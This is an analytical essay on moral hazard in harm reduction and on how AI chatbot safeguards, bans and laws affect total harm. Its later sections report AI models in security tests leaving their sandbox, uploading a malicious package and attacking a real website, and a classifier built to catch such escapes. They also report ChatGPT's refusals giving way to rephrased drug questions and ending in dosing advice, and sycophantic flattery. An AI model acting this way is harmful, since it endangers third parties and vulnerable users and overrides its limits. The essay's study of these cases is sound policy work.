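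Moral hazard has been worse with insurance than with safety equipment. *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) cites one study that found drivers' behavioural response to seat belts was small compared with the belts' benefit, and another that found car insurance causes a large increase in traffic deaths. The break-even formula explains the difference. Seat belts make crashes less deadly, so they can reduce deaths overall even if people drive somewhat worse. Insurance changes who pays for a crash but not how badly people are hurt, so *r* is zero and any extra risk-taking adds to the harm.

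The visibility of a safety measure may matter too. The National Academies chapter quotes a 1991 book on traffic safety that found no measurable change in behaviour when a measure was "largely invisible to the user", or when it affected only the outcome of a crash and not its likelihood. The air-bag study fits the second finding poorly, since air bags affect only the outcome of a crash, yet deaths outside the car went up.

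People changed their behaviour much more in response to HIV treatment than to seat belts. Doleac and Mukherjee describe a 2006 study by Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman that found that treating people with HIV more than doubled their number of sexual partners and contributed to a large rise in new infections. If infections rise roughly in line with partners, treatment would have had to cut the chance of transmission per partner by more than half to prevent an increase. Patients presumably took more partners because their own risk of dying had fallen a great deal, but their partners' risk had not fallen as far. A full account would also have to include the lives that treatment saved.

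None of 11 evaluations of sex-education courses reviewed in 1997 found a significant increase in how often teenagers had sex, and four studies of schools that handed out condoms found little evidence that more pupils became sexually active. But most of these programmes did not increase condom use either, so they don't really test whether people compensate for added safety by taking more risks. In Seattle, students took large numbers of condoms from baskets and vending machines, probably in place of ones they would have got elsewhere.

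### The naloxone dispute

Doleac and Mukherjee made the most prominent claim that moral hazard had cancelled the benefit of a harm-reduction measure. American states relaxed their rules on naloxone at different times, for example by letting people buy it at a pharmacy without an individual prescription. The two economists compared places with and without such a law, before and after it took effect. This difference-in-differences method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without the laws. Most of the data covered 2010 to 2015. The analysis focused on urban areas and adjusted for other opioid laws, police numbers and existing trends in each state.

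| Outcome in urban areas | Estimated change after a naloxone law (2018 draft) |
|---|---|
| Google searches for naloxone | +7% |
| Google searches for drug rehabilitation | −1.4% |
| Arrests for possessing opioids | +17% |
| Arrests for selling opioids | +27% |
| Opioid-related emergency room visits | +15% |
| Opioid-related theft | +30% |
| Opioid-related deaths | No effect on average; +14% in the Midwest |

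Doleac and Mukherjee concluded that people used opioids more often, or in stronger forms, when they had naloxone as a safety net. Their results have other possible explanations. People revived by naloxone may keep using drugs and later return to hospital or steal, even if no one has become more willing to take risks. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledged that they could not separate this effect from moral hazard. Emergency visits can also rise because bystanders become more willing to call for help, though deaths should then fall. A study from the same period by Rees and colleagues, using yearly state figures up to 2014, found that naloxone access laws substantially reduced deaths. Doleac and Mukherjee argued that their monthly local data, which included 2015, gave a more precise answer.

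The draft met a hostile reception. Some critics questioned the dates it assigned to the laws, and others pointed out that it ignored the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Reviewed Work*, a critique from the think tank R Street, objected that the study followed the effects of each law for at most 12 months. The authors replied in *The moral hazard of life-saving innovations* (2018) that adjusting for Medicaid did not weaken their results. They conceded that earlier dates were defensible in five states, but reported that using them changed almost nothing.

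The published version, Doleac and Mukherjee's *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), does not use the term "moral hazard" in its title. Its abstract still reports more emergency visits and theft and no measurable net reduction in deaths, but it does not mention the Midwest, and it calls naloxone's role in harm reduction "clear and important".

The Australian health economist Sergey Alexeev then tried to reproduce the work. Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, which first appeared online in March 2025, reports that the Google data have no verifiable origin, that the dates of the laws are wrong and that the statistical tests are invalid. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, an article in a magazine sympathetic to harm reduction, gives more detail:

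- Alexeev could not obtain Google search figures for naloxone at the local, month-by-month level the study required.
- The police records he downloaded showed almost no opioid-related thefts in 2015, which did not match the original results.
- In the hospital data, 15 states lacked figures for some quarters and 10 had figures that differed from those in the original study. West Virginia and Pennsylvania, two states with severe overdose problems, were missing altogether.

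Alexeev corrected the hospital data and the dates, and added another comparison group (a triple-difference design). The increase in emergency admissions disappeared, leaving what he described to Filter as "a very precise zero". The authors' 2018 defence of their dates predates this work and does not address the missing hospital data or the origin of the search figures. If the data problems are as Alexeev describes them, the evidence that people took more risks no longer holds. But his re-analysis concerns emergency admissions, so it does not show that the laws saved lives.

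A simpler explanation for the lack of effect on deaths is that the early laws put little naloxone into people's hands. NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025) summarises a study by Peet, Powell and Pacula that used pharmacy insurance claims. Before the nasal spray Narcan arrived in 2016, a law allowing pharmacists to dispense naloxone directly added only 1.4 claims per 100,000 residents each quarter, and deaths from non-synthetic opioids did not change. Laws adopted after Narcan added 12.7 claims, and those deaths fell by 39%. Doleac and Mukherjee's data end in 2015, before the spray was available. Pharmacy claims exclude the kits that community groups hand out, which in Baltimore rose from about 500 a year to more than 9,000 in 2016. Neither the laws nor the spray reduced deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids, whose overdoses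 often take more than one dose of naloxone to reverse.

State-level figures are only indirect evidence of what individuals do. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) followed 189 people in Melbourne who injected drugs and had received naloxone and training in how to use it. They reported an average of 10.0 injections a week before training and 12.9 after it. But when the researchers compared each person with their own earlier record and adjusted for changes such as housing and drug treatment, they estimated a 9% fall, with a confidence interval from a 31% fall to a 20% rise. Participants also did not use drugs alone more often, which is one of the main risks for a fatal overdose. An earlier review of five studies also found no increase in heroin use.

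Under the break-even formula, a 20% rise in injecting, the upper limit, would cancel the benefit only if naloxone cut the risk of death per injection by less than 17%. The Melbourne study relied on self-reports and could not show whether naloxone leads others to start injecting, but its results make the severe form of the objection unlikely among existing users.

Even a real moral hazard would not settle what to do. In The Incidental Economist's *Should Doctors Use Naloxone Even If It Doesn't Save Lives?*, Bill Gardner imagines a doctor who accepts Doleac and Mukherjee's 2018 findings and has a patient overdosing in front of her. Letting him die would save others only if one more death, on top of more than 50,000 a year, scared people out of using opioids. Governments can also combine naloxone with better access to treatment, which would limit any growth in use. Doleac and Mukherjee found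 that deaths rose more where treatment was scarce, and they recommended much the same.

### Needle exchange and overdose deaths

The better evidence for the severe form comes from needle exchanges. Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, compared 79 American counties where exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. In her main analysis, opening an exchange reduced HIV diagnoses by 15%, or about one a year per 100,000 residents, and by as much as 18.2% in other versions of the analysis. It also increased opioid deaths by 21.6%, or about two per 100,000. By these estimates, an exchange could reduce HIV as intended and still leave a county worse off.

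Packham ran the analysis 105 ways, changing the sample, the comparison counties and the statistical model. Every version showed more opioid deaths, and 76 of the results were statistically significant at the 5% level. The fall in HIV was less consistent, with only 24 results significant even at the 10% level. The increase in deaths was largest in rural counties and came mainly from exchanges that opened after 2013, when fentanyl was spreading.

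Packham suggests that free equipment and contact with other users led people to inject more or to find stronger drugs. A sterile syringe does not prevent overdoses, so *r* is zero for overdoses and any extra injecting leads to more deaths. However, she had only indirect evidence of injecting, such as arrests and emergency visits, and the reviews discussed earlier mostly found that attending a needle exchange did not increase drug use.

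Alternatively, counties may have opened exchanges because their drug supply was becoming more dangerous. In *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real world drug environments*, a review for the R Street Institute, McKenna argues that fentanyl arrived at different times in different places and that local workers may have used early signs of it to push for a programme. Packham found no difference in trends before the openings, and her result held when she compared counties with their neighbours. Those checks work well for slow-moving differences, but less well for a sudden local wave of fentanyl that prompts an opening in the same year. Studies of decriminalisation in Oregon disagree because of the same problem.

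McKenna's other criticisms are weaker. She suggests that the study left out exchanges that closed because nobody needed them, so that only the worst-hit counties remained in the sample. But Packham found only two closures. McKenna also says that some exchanges operated unofficially before their recorded opening. This would make the comparison less accurate, but it would not obviously create a rise in deaths.

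Packham's result is unconfirmed but worth taking seriously, especially for exchanges with little treatment nearby. She had detailed records for one exchange, in Portsmouth, Ohio, where only 1% of clients accepted a referral to treatment. Her study also illustrates the risk of judging a measure only by the harm it targets, since anyone counting only HIV diagnoses would have judged these openings a success.

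### Whether safer assistants would make users careless

None of these studies involved AI assistants, so they cannot provide a value of *g* for one. Drivers, drug users and HIV patients responded to very different degrees, and there is no good reason to assume that someone asking a chatbot about a rash would respond like any one of these groups. The studies do help identify what a designer should worry about.

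Reduced checking may matter more than extra use. Suppose an assistant gives 10 dangerously wrong answers in every 1,000, and users catch half of them by checking other sources, so 5 do harm. The developer then cuts the errors by 30%, to 7. If users now trust the assistant more and catch only a quarter of its errors, 5.25 do harm. Harm has risen even though nobody uses the assistant more, and a test of the model alone would show only the 30% drop in errors.

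If the observation about invisible safety measures in cars also applies to AI, the form of a safeguard will affect how people respond to it. Users can't directly see that a model has been retrained to make fewer medical errors, but they are likely to notice a badge saying that doctors have reviewed its health advice, and the badge may encourage them to stop checking that advice. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving some users only the badge and others only the better model, then recording how often each group used the assistant and verified its answers. Asking people how much they trust the assistant would not be enough, because in the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, lower trust did not make people harder to sway.

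Removing sycophancy could reduce use as well as harm per use, the opposite of the usual worry, because participants in those experiments were readier to return to the flattering assistant. The public would then face no trade-off, but the company would lose business. The moral-hazard objection applies more naturally to safety features that make a product more attractive, such as a teenage mode that persuades parents to allow a companion chatbot. The effect on total harm then depends partly on what the chatbot replaces, which is Cawley and Dragone's question about substitutes. Total harm may fall if it replaces a more manipulative chatbot, but may rise if it replaces an evening with friends. Extra use can also increase harm to third parties, as riskier driving did for pedestrians in the air-bag study.

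### Whether safeguards encourage riskier releases

Developers can also respond to better safeguards by taking more risk. A company that would have held back a model because it gave dangerous answers may release it once a filter catches most of them. In the extreme case, which traffic researchers call risk homeostasis, people adjust their behaviour to keep their risk constant. Whether drivers do this is disputed, but a company could do it unintentionally by releasing any model whose estimated risk, after safeguards, falls below a fixed threshold. Each improvement in safeguards would then allow the company to release a model that is more dangerous without them.

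A simple invented model shows when this would happen. Let *x* be the harm a model would do without safeguards, and suppose that more capable models have a higher *x*. The company's gain from releasing a riskier model is *b* × ln(*x*), so each further step in capability earns it less than the last. Safeguards remove a fraction *r* of the harm, and the company bears a share *s* of what remains, through lawsuits or lost customers. It chooses *x* to maximise:

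*b* × ln(*x*) − *s* × (1 − *r*) × *x*

The company's best choice is *x* = *b* / (*s* × (1 − *r*)). The harm that reaches the public is (1 − *r*) × *x*, which equals *b* / *s*, so it depends only on how much the company gains from risk (*b*) and how much of the damage it pays for (*s*). If the safeguards become 30% effective, the company releases a model that is 43% more hazardous, which is exactly the break-even growth. Fiercer competition would raise *b* if customers leave any company that falls behind, and stronger liability would raise *s*.

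The cancellation is exact only because the gains from capability are assumed to be logarithmic. If they tail off faster than that, safeguards reduce harm, and if they tail off more slowly, safeguards increase it. The argument also doesn't apply to a company that would release its most capable model anyway. That company has nothing riskier to release, so its safeguards reduce harm by the full amount. Whether safeguards backfire therefore depends on whether the company would have held the model back without them. Outsiders can rarely know this, and the studies of drivers and drug users don't help, because they concern the people who face a hazard, not the firms that sell it.

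Overrated safeguards are more dangerous than safeguards everyone knows are weak. Suppose the company in the example believes its filter removes half the harm when it really removes a fifth. It will release a model twice as hazardous as it would without the filter, and the public will suffer 60% more harm. A company can limit this danger by deciding what it would release with no safeguards, and by requiring strong evidence of how well a safeguard works before relying on it to release anything riskier.

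## Choosing between blocking a use and making it safer

A developer that finds people coming to harm through one use of its assistant can block that use or keep it available in a safer form. It can also do both, for different people. The flavoured vapes that the FDA authorised, for example, work for people aged 21 and over and lock out everyone younger. Five questions can guide the choice:

1. Is the harm reversible?
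2. Does it fall on third parties?
3. Can the user consent to it?
4. Would blocking mainly cause displacement?
5. Could the developer fix the product instead?

The developer should ask these questions about one use by one group of people, such as romantic role-play with under-18s. The questions have no single answer for a whole product, because the same assistant may play a 14-year-old's boyfriend and also help her with algebra.

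A harm is reversible if the person can get back to roughly where they were without much difficulty. Someone who stays up too late chatting can sleep the next night, but nobody can undo a death or recall a stolen customer database. Reversibility matters most when there is little evidence about a feature's effects. The developer can keep the feature running while measuring and adjusting it if the harm is reversible, but otherwise needs evidence before release to avoid learning about the harm from the first people who suffer it. Small harms can also build up into lasting ones, as when a teenager spends three years talking to a chatbot instead of to classmates.

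Users can accept risks for themselves but not for other people, and only if they understand the risk and are free to refuse it. An adult who knows that a chatbot is taking up her evenings can accept that, but she can't consent to flattery that she mistakes for objective advice.

A serious, irreversible harm to someone who hasn't agreed to it is reason enough to block a use first and gather evidence afterwards. If the harm is reversible and falls on a consenting adult, that is a reason to keep the use available and reduce the damage. In cases between these, the choice depends largely on what users would turn to instead and how soon the problem could be fixed. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, which left users little time to find a substitute, but many users will find one if a fix takes a year.

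### Counting displacement

Suppose a developer blocks a use, a share *d* of it moves elsewhere, and each hour there does *k* times as much harm. Then:

harm after blocking = old harm × *d* × *k*

If a use is made safer instead of blocked, the moral-hazard formula gives the remaining harm as old harm × (1 − *r*) × (1 + *g*), where *r* is the fraction by which harm per use falls and *g* is the fraction by which use grows.

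The hypothetical assistant causes 200 harmful episodes a month, and a safer version would cut them to 140. If the developer blocks the use and half of it moves to an equally harmful rival, 100 episodes remain, so blocking is better. If the rival is twice as harmful, the total stays at 200, so the safer version is better. The two policies break even when the rival is 1.4 times as harmful. The developer couldn't see the remaining episodes in its own records, which would show none after the block. This comparison also leaves out whatever good the use did.

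Prison stops much drug use, which lowers *d*, but makes some of the remaining use more harmful, which raises *k*. Restrictions on vaping may also raise *k* if they lead some teenagers to smoke cigarettes instead.

### An adult's long evening chats

A man of 45 might spend two hours most evenings talking to a general assistant about his divorce, losing sleep and seeing less of his friends. He can reverse both of these harms. Flattering replies could also harm his former wife, because they made participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues less willing to repair a relationship. He can consent to spending his evenings this way, but not to flattery he is unaware of. If the developer cuts him off, he can open a rival app within a minute. The developer can reduce the flattery by retraining the model.

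These answers favour keeping the chats available and fixing the sycophancy, the only measure here that also helps his former wife. Break reminders, limits and usage reports can then help reduce the hours he spends chatting. If he begins to talk about suicide, the possible harm is irreversible, so the assistant should respond differently and help him reach a person. Shutting him out, however, could leave him with nobody to talk to.

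Blocking would also take away something that some adults value. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, cites a study of students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% of whom reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Adults in intimate relationships with companion chatbots have also been greatly distressed when a company changed the chatbot's personality. But the brief also cites research that found some advantages in moderate use and more loneliness and lower well-being with heavy, long-term use. If people in such research choose how much they chat, the loneliness finding may arise because lonelier people chat more.

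### A child's romantic companion

When a 14-year-old talks every night to a chatbot that plays her boyfriend, much of the possible harm is hard to reverse, and the worst is death. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a Colorado girl who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The timing alone doesn't establish that a chatbot caused her death, and most children who use companion chatbots will not suffer such severe harm. A more common danger is that a girl who practises romance with a partner who never disagrees will learn less about handling a real relationship. The American Psychological Association has warned that relationships with chatbots may displace or interfere with healthy ones.

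A 14-year-old's consent also counts for less than an adult's. Bernstein points out that the brain regions that process social reward develop rapidly in adolescence, while the region that governs impulse control doesn't mature until the mid-twenties. By that standard many university students can't fully consent either, so 18 is partly a convenient cutoff. But a 14-year-old is well below it, and a company that earns money from her attention is a poor judge of her interests.

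Displacement is a serious concern, because a girl who loses access to a chatbot boyfriend on one product can probably find another elsewhere. According to surveys that Bernstein cites, 64% of teenagers use chatbots and 33% have used them for personal interactions such as emotional support, friendship or romance. General-purpose products, including ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI, now have companion features too.

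A developer could train the chatbot to respond well when a young user talks about self-harm and to stop flattering her. The developer can't fix the simulated romance in the same way, because that is what the product offers. The best answer in this case is therefore to block simulated romance for under-18s and keep homework help, general questions and crisis support available. People who agree on this still disagree about non-romantic companionship and about whether a company should have to prove its product is safe before any child can use it.

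### Bernstein's recall argument

Bernstein argues that the proposed bans on AI companions for children are better understood as recalls. A car maker that recalls a model with faulty brakes takes it off the road until the brakes work. In the same way, a law could take companion chatbots away from minors until companies redesign them and show that they are safe. New products would need approval before launch, as new drugs do.

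The brief describes three kinds of harm. AI companions without guardrails may encourage self-harm or sexually exploit minors. Companies may design companions to create dependence, for example by having a chatbot plead with a user who tries to leave. And children who rely on companions may not develop the social skills for friendships. Bernstein says most laws address only the missing guardrails. A company seeking approval would have to show that its product stays within guardrails, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships.

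Competition is central to Bernstein's argument. A company that makes its AI companion less addictive loses users to rivals that don't, so Bernstein expects no company to act alone. A legal minimum would apply to all of them. Regulators might not need to enforce it often. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, and companies make them because a regulator could force them to. A regulator's refusal to approve a product also doesn't have to be final. More than a third of new drug applications to the FDA first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval.

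Software makes recalls easier. Car makers already fix some defects with over-the-air updates, and an AI company could disable a harmful feature overnight without users having to do anything. OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew its April 2025 update, though no regulator could have required it to.

The comparison is weaker for how products return to the market. A car maker can show within weeks that new brakes work. To show that a companion doesn't harm children's social development, a company would have to spend years following children who use it, which a ban would prevent. Bernstein suggests testing withdrawn products "on a limited basis", but the brief doesn't specify how long a trial should last or how much harm would be acceptable. Without such a standard, a recall could become a permanent ban. Drug regulators don't demand zero harm, and a workable rule for companions would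 also have to weigh benefits against risks.

Some of the evidence of harm is also indirect. Bernstein reports that people aged 15 to 24 spent roughly 150 minutes a day in person with friends in 2003 and 35 minutes in 2024. Companion chatbots weren't common for most of that period, so they can't explain much of the decline. But the decline does mean that many young people now spend little time with friends that chatbots could displace.

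### The case for safeguards and continued access

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) calls for transparency, better parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose considers age checks, content restrictions and blanket bans ineffective in social media policy, criticises legislators for copying them for chatbots, and warns that bans would cut children off from useful tools.

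That warning depends largely on how a law defines a companion. AB 1064, a 2025 California bill, covered systems that simulate a "humanlike relationship" by remembering personal information and asking unprompted emotional questions, according to Newsday. The technology industry argued that the bill would take away AI tutors. A tutor that remembers which fractions a pupil got wrong and asks whether she is nervous about tomorrow's test could arguably qualify. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that the bill targeted erotica and addictive engagement and would still have allowed educational tools. Clearer drafting, such as an exemption for tutors that don't simulate friendship or romance, could settle much of this dispute.

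Parental controls are a weaker alternative than Ambrose suggests. Bernstein says that children routinely get around them and that companies have little incentive to enforce them. The controls also require a parent with the time and knowledge to use them, and the children most attached to a chatbot may be those with the least support at home.

Bans face a similar problem, because a company must know which users are under 18 before it can exclude them. Bernstein accepts that some children will get through, but argues that the law should aim to make exclusion the default, not to achieve perfect compliance. App stores could remove companions that break the rules, including those run from abroad. Bernstein's answer is reasonable if a child who gets through is no worse off than before. But a 15-year-old who claims to be 30 may get the adult version, with none of the protections designed for teenagers.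 A ban therefore needs a safe adult version as well as an age check.

Commercial interests complicate the argument for access. McQue reports that technology companies have tried to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. The objections to broad bans may still be right, but a legislator should ask whether an exemption protects a useful activity or a particular company's product.

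### What legislators have chosen

California has so far preferred safeguards to a ban on companions. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter competing bill (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). Under AB 1064, as ArcaMax described it, companies could have offered companions to minors only if the chatbot wasn't "foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. This came close to Bernstein's idea of a recall, because a safe enough product could have stayed on the market. The test was also very demanding, since developers can reduce the chance of a harmful reply from a language model but can rarely rule it out.

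| Measure | Main effect on minors' use of chatbots | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Requires monitoring for suicidal thoughts, referral to help, limits on sexual content and break reminders | Signed October 2025 |
| AB 1064, California | Would have barred companions that were "foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct | Vetoed October 2025 |
| SB 1119, California | Sets time limits and requires safety plans, mental-health resources and alerts to parents about self-harm | Signed September 2026 |
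| S9051, New York | Would prohibit particular companion features for under-18s | Passed both houses in 2026 |
| GUARD Act, federal | Would ban AI companions for minors | Reached the Senate calendar in May 2026 |

CalMatters (2025) set out the requirements of SB 243. Some child-safety groups had withdrawn their support for the bill over what they called "industry-friendly exemptions", while the trade group TechNet still opposed it. SB 1119 goes further, and Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it and that companies could face legal liability for failing to act. Legislators named the law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The state senate had passed an earlier version 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026).

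New York's bill would regulate features. The law firm Fox Rothschild says it would prohibit certain outputs for under-18s, including flattery, emotional appeals and any suggestion that the AI is human or has a relationship with the user. Regulating features fits the five questions better than banning a whole product, because it targets the causes of dependence. But the prohibited outputs also include anything framed as the AI's personal opinion, so an AI tutor that told a pupil "I think your second paragraph is stronger" might break the law. The state's Business Council argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that the bill still needed Governor Hochul's approval.

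The federal GUARD Act comes closest to prohibition. It would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. It reached the Senate calendar on 11 May, the latest action listed in Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* (2025). Civil liberties and privacy groups consider its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

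Congress is also considering milder measures. In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package that would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's access to chatbots. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, describes a dispute with the House over whether technology companies should have a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, reported that the House had passed its own package without that duty in June, by 267 votes to 117.

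Other states have moved faster than Congress. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted chatbot laws in 15 states, a count that predates SB 1119. Many require a chatbot to disclose at intervals that it isn't human. Some go further, and MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the year's legislation includes requirements to stop chatbots from simulating romance with children. Such a requirement is close to the narrow block that suits the 14-year-old's case.

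### What bans can and cannot show

There isn't much evidence yet about the outcomes of these laws. AB 1064 never took effect, and SB 1119 became law too recently for anyone to know whether it makes children safer. Its supporters can describe plausible benefits but can't yet cite a measured fall in self-harm.

Companies can also impose bans themselves. Bernstein cites a November 2025 *Washington Post* report on Character.AI's decision to ban teenagers from its AI companions. The number of teenagers who left Character.AI would not be enough to judge the ban, because some may have spent the time with friends, while others may have moved to a general assistant or lied about their age. A useful study would follow the same teenagers across all the chatbots they use and record their sleep, loneliness and contact with friends. It could also compare users just under 18 with users who had just turned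 18 and kept their access, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

Social media laws raise the same question of displacement. AB 1709, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1119, gives companies a choice. They can switch off "addictive" features, such as autoplay and feeds that never end, for anyone under 16, or they can bar under-16s altogether. In principle this rewards making the product safer, because a company can keep its younger users by removing the features. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the law defines those features so broadly that it amounts to a full ban. Whether the law works as a safety standard or a ban will depend partly on whether companies remove the features or exclude younger users because that is cheaper.

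### An agent that can act on outside websites

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as filling in forms or running code, as well as writing replies. Its mistakes can harm people who have never used it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

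The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download Python code, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products. Such events appear to be very rare, but a low rate per task can still produce many victims if agents carry out hundreds of millions of tasks.

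In this case, the answers to the first three questions strongly favour blocking. PyPI can delete a malicious package, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. The harm falls on third parties, and neither Anthropic nor a user can consent for them. Displacement hardly matters in a company's own tests, since cutting off internet access doesn't send anyone to a rival. It matters more for customers, because if a company blocked every action on outside websites, some people would switch to an agent with fewer safeguards or give their passwords to an unofficial tool.

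Several repairs are possible, but instructions alone look inadequate. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This assessment is a good reason to apply the tightest block to cybersecurity work, though it is the developer's own judgement of its product.

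A repair that works outside the model is more dependable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that checks the model's actions as they happen. If a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier is meant to block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. This can stop dangerous actions without banning agents altogether. It can't catch everything, because some harmful actions look ordinary. For example, an agent that submits a false complaint about a restaurant fills in the same form as an honest customer.

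A designer can therefore set different rules for different actions. An agent can usually read public web pages freely. If a mistake would harm only the user, as with the wrong train ticket, the user's approval is enough. The developer should block attacks on somebody else's server, even if the user approves them, unless the server's owner has agreed to the test. Publishing code and submitting reports fall between these cases, and the developer should allow them only after tests on copies of real websites show that the agent stops when it meets a restriction.

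## Answering dangerous questions: refusal, partial answers and safer-use advice

A developer that allows a subject still has to decide how the assistant should answer dangerous questions about it. Suppose a man asks how much alcohol he can drink while taking an opioid painkiller. The assistant can refuse to discuss it, answer in full and name an amount, or give safety information while withholding whatever would directly cause harm. With the last option, it would explain that alcohol and opioids both slow breathing, advise him not to combine them, describe the signs of an overdose and tell him whom to call.

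A refusal can't give the user a wrong figure, but he learns nothing from it and may drink anyway. Models trained to refuse also tend to turn away harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as a worried wife asking about the same two substances. A full answer might suit a pharmacist but could kill someone who misjudges his own tolerance. The partial answer is closest to harm reduction, but it works only if the assistant gets the facts right and keeps withholding the dangerous detail when the user presses for it.

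### The Sam Nelson case

Sam Nelson, the California student mentioned earlier, received all three kinds of answer. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) reconstructs what happened from chat logs that his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave the newspaper.

In November 2023, when he was 18, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, would give him a strong high. He wrote that he wanted to avoid an overdose and had found little information online. ChatGPT refused and suggested he speak to a health care professional. Nelson replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then", and closed the tab.

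ChatGPT's refusals weakened over the next 18 months. In February 2025 Nelson asked whether he could safely combine a "high dose" of Xanax, a sedative, with cannabis, and ChatGPT said no. He changed the wording to "moderate amount" and got specific advice on taking both. In another chat, ChatGPT endorsed his plan to take more cough syrup next time and praised his "good harm reduction instincts". Nelson sometimes presented his questions as theoretical and sometimes ordered the chatbot not to dodge them. SFGATE could not establish why the safeguards weakened, but it suggests two possible causes. OpenAI has acknowledged that safety training can degrade as an exchange gets longer. ChatGPT also drew on a stored history of Nelson's earlier chats, which was full by the time he died.

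Two weeks before Nelson's death, a friend used his account to report that he had taken an enormous quantity of Xanax. ChatGPT correctly called this a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. But over the next ten hours, the same chat moved on to how he could lower his tolerance. When Nelson asked about blurred vision and told ChatGPT to leave out the dangers, it called the symptom normal for the drugs he had taken. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers.

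In May 2025 Nelson told his mother about his struggles with alcohol, and on 30 May they visited a clinic together. Shortly after midnight he told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom and asked whether Xanax could relieve the nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants such as alcohol. It then recommended a dose and offered to suggest other measures, including another drug, if the nausea continued. His mother found him that afternoon, and paramedics could not revive him. The toxicology report identified a fatal combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which had probably suppressed his breathing.

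His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safety measures to increase engagement, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a statement from the family's side, a lawyer said that ChatGPT had not given even a basic warning that the mix could be fatal. The logs that SFGATE describes do contain a warning of danger, so the stronger criticism concerns what came after that warning. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and told SFGATE that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely.

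### Why the warning did not make the advice safer

ChatGPT's last answer to Nelson was worse than a clear refusal or sound safety advice. Someone who reads that a combination is dangerous, and then reads an amount, will reasonably assume that the amount allows for the danger, but this one did not. Smolin said he would never recommend any dose of another depressant to someone using kratom.

The condition about alcohol was correct, but it left the most important check to a nauseated 19-year-old who had been drinking. Smolin criticized chatbots for not asking the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires. Before saying anything about Xanax, a clinician would have asked what else Nelson had taken.

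A refusal would have given him no explanation, but also no amount and no reassurance. Sound advice would have included a plain warning not to take Xanax, alcohol or any other depressant, and instructions not to stay alone, to contact a poison centre about the nausea, and to call an ambulance if he became hard to wake or his breathing slowed. Neither answer would have encouraged him to add another depressant, though either might not have saved him. The refusal in 2023 did not stop him using kratom, and his blood contained alcohol despite the condition in the last answer.

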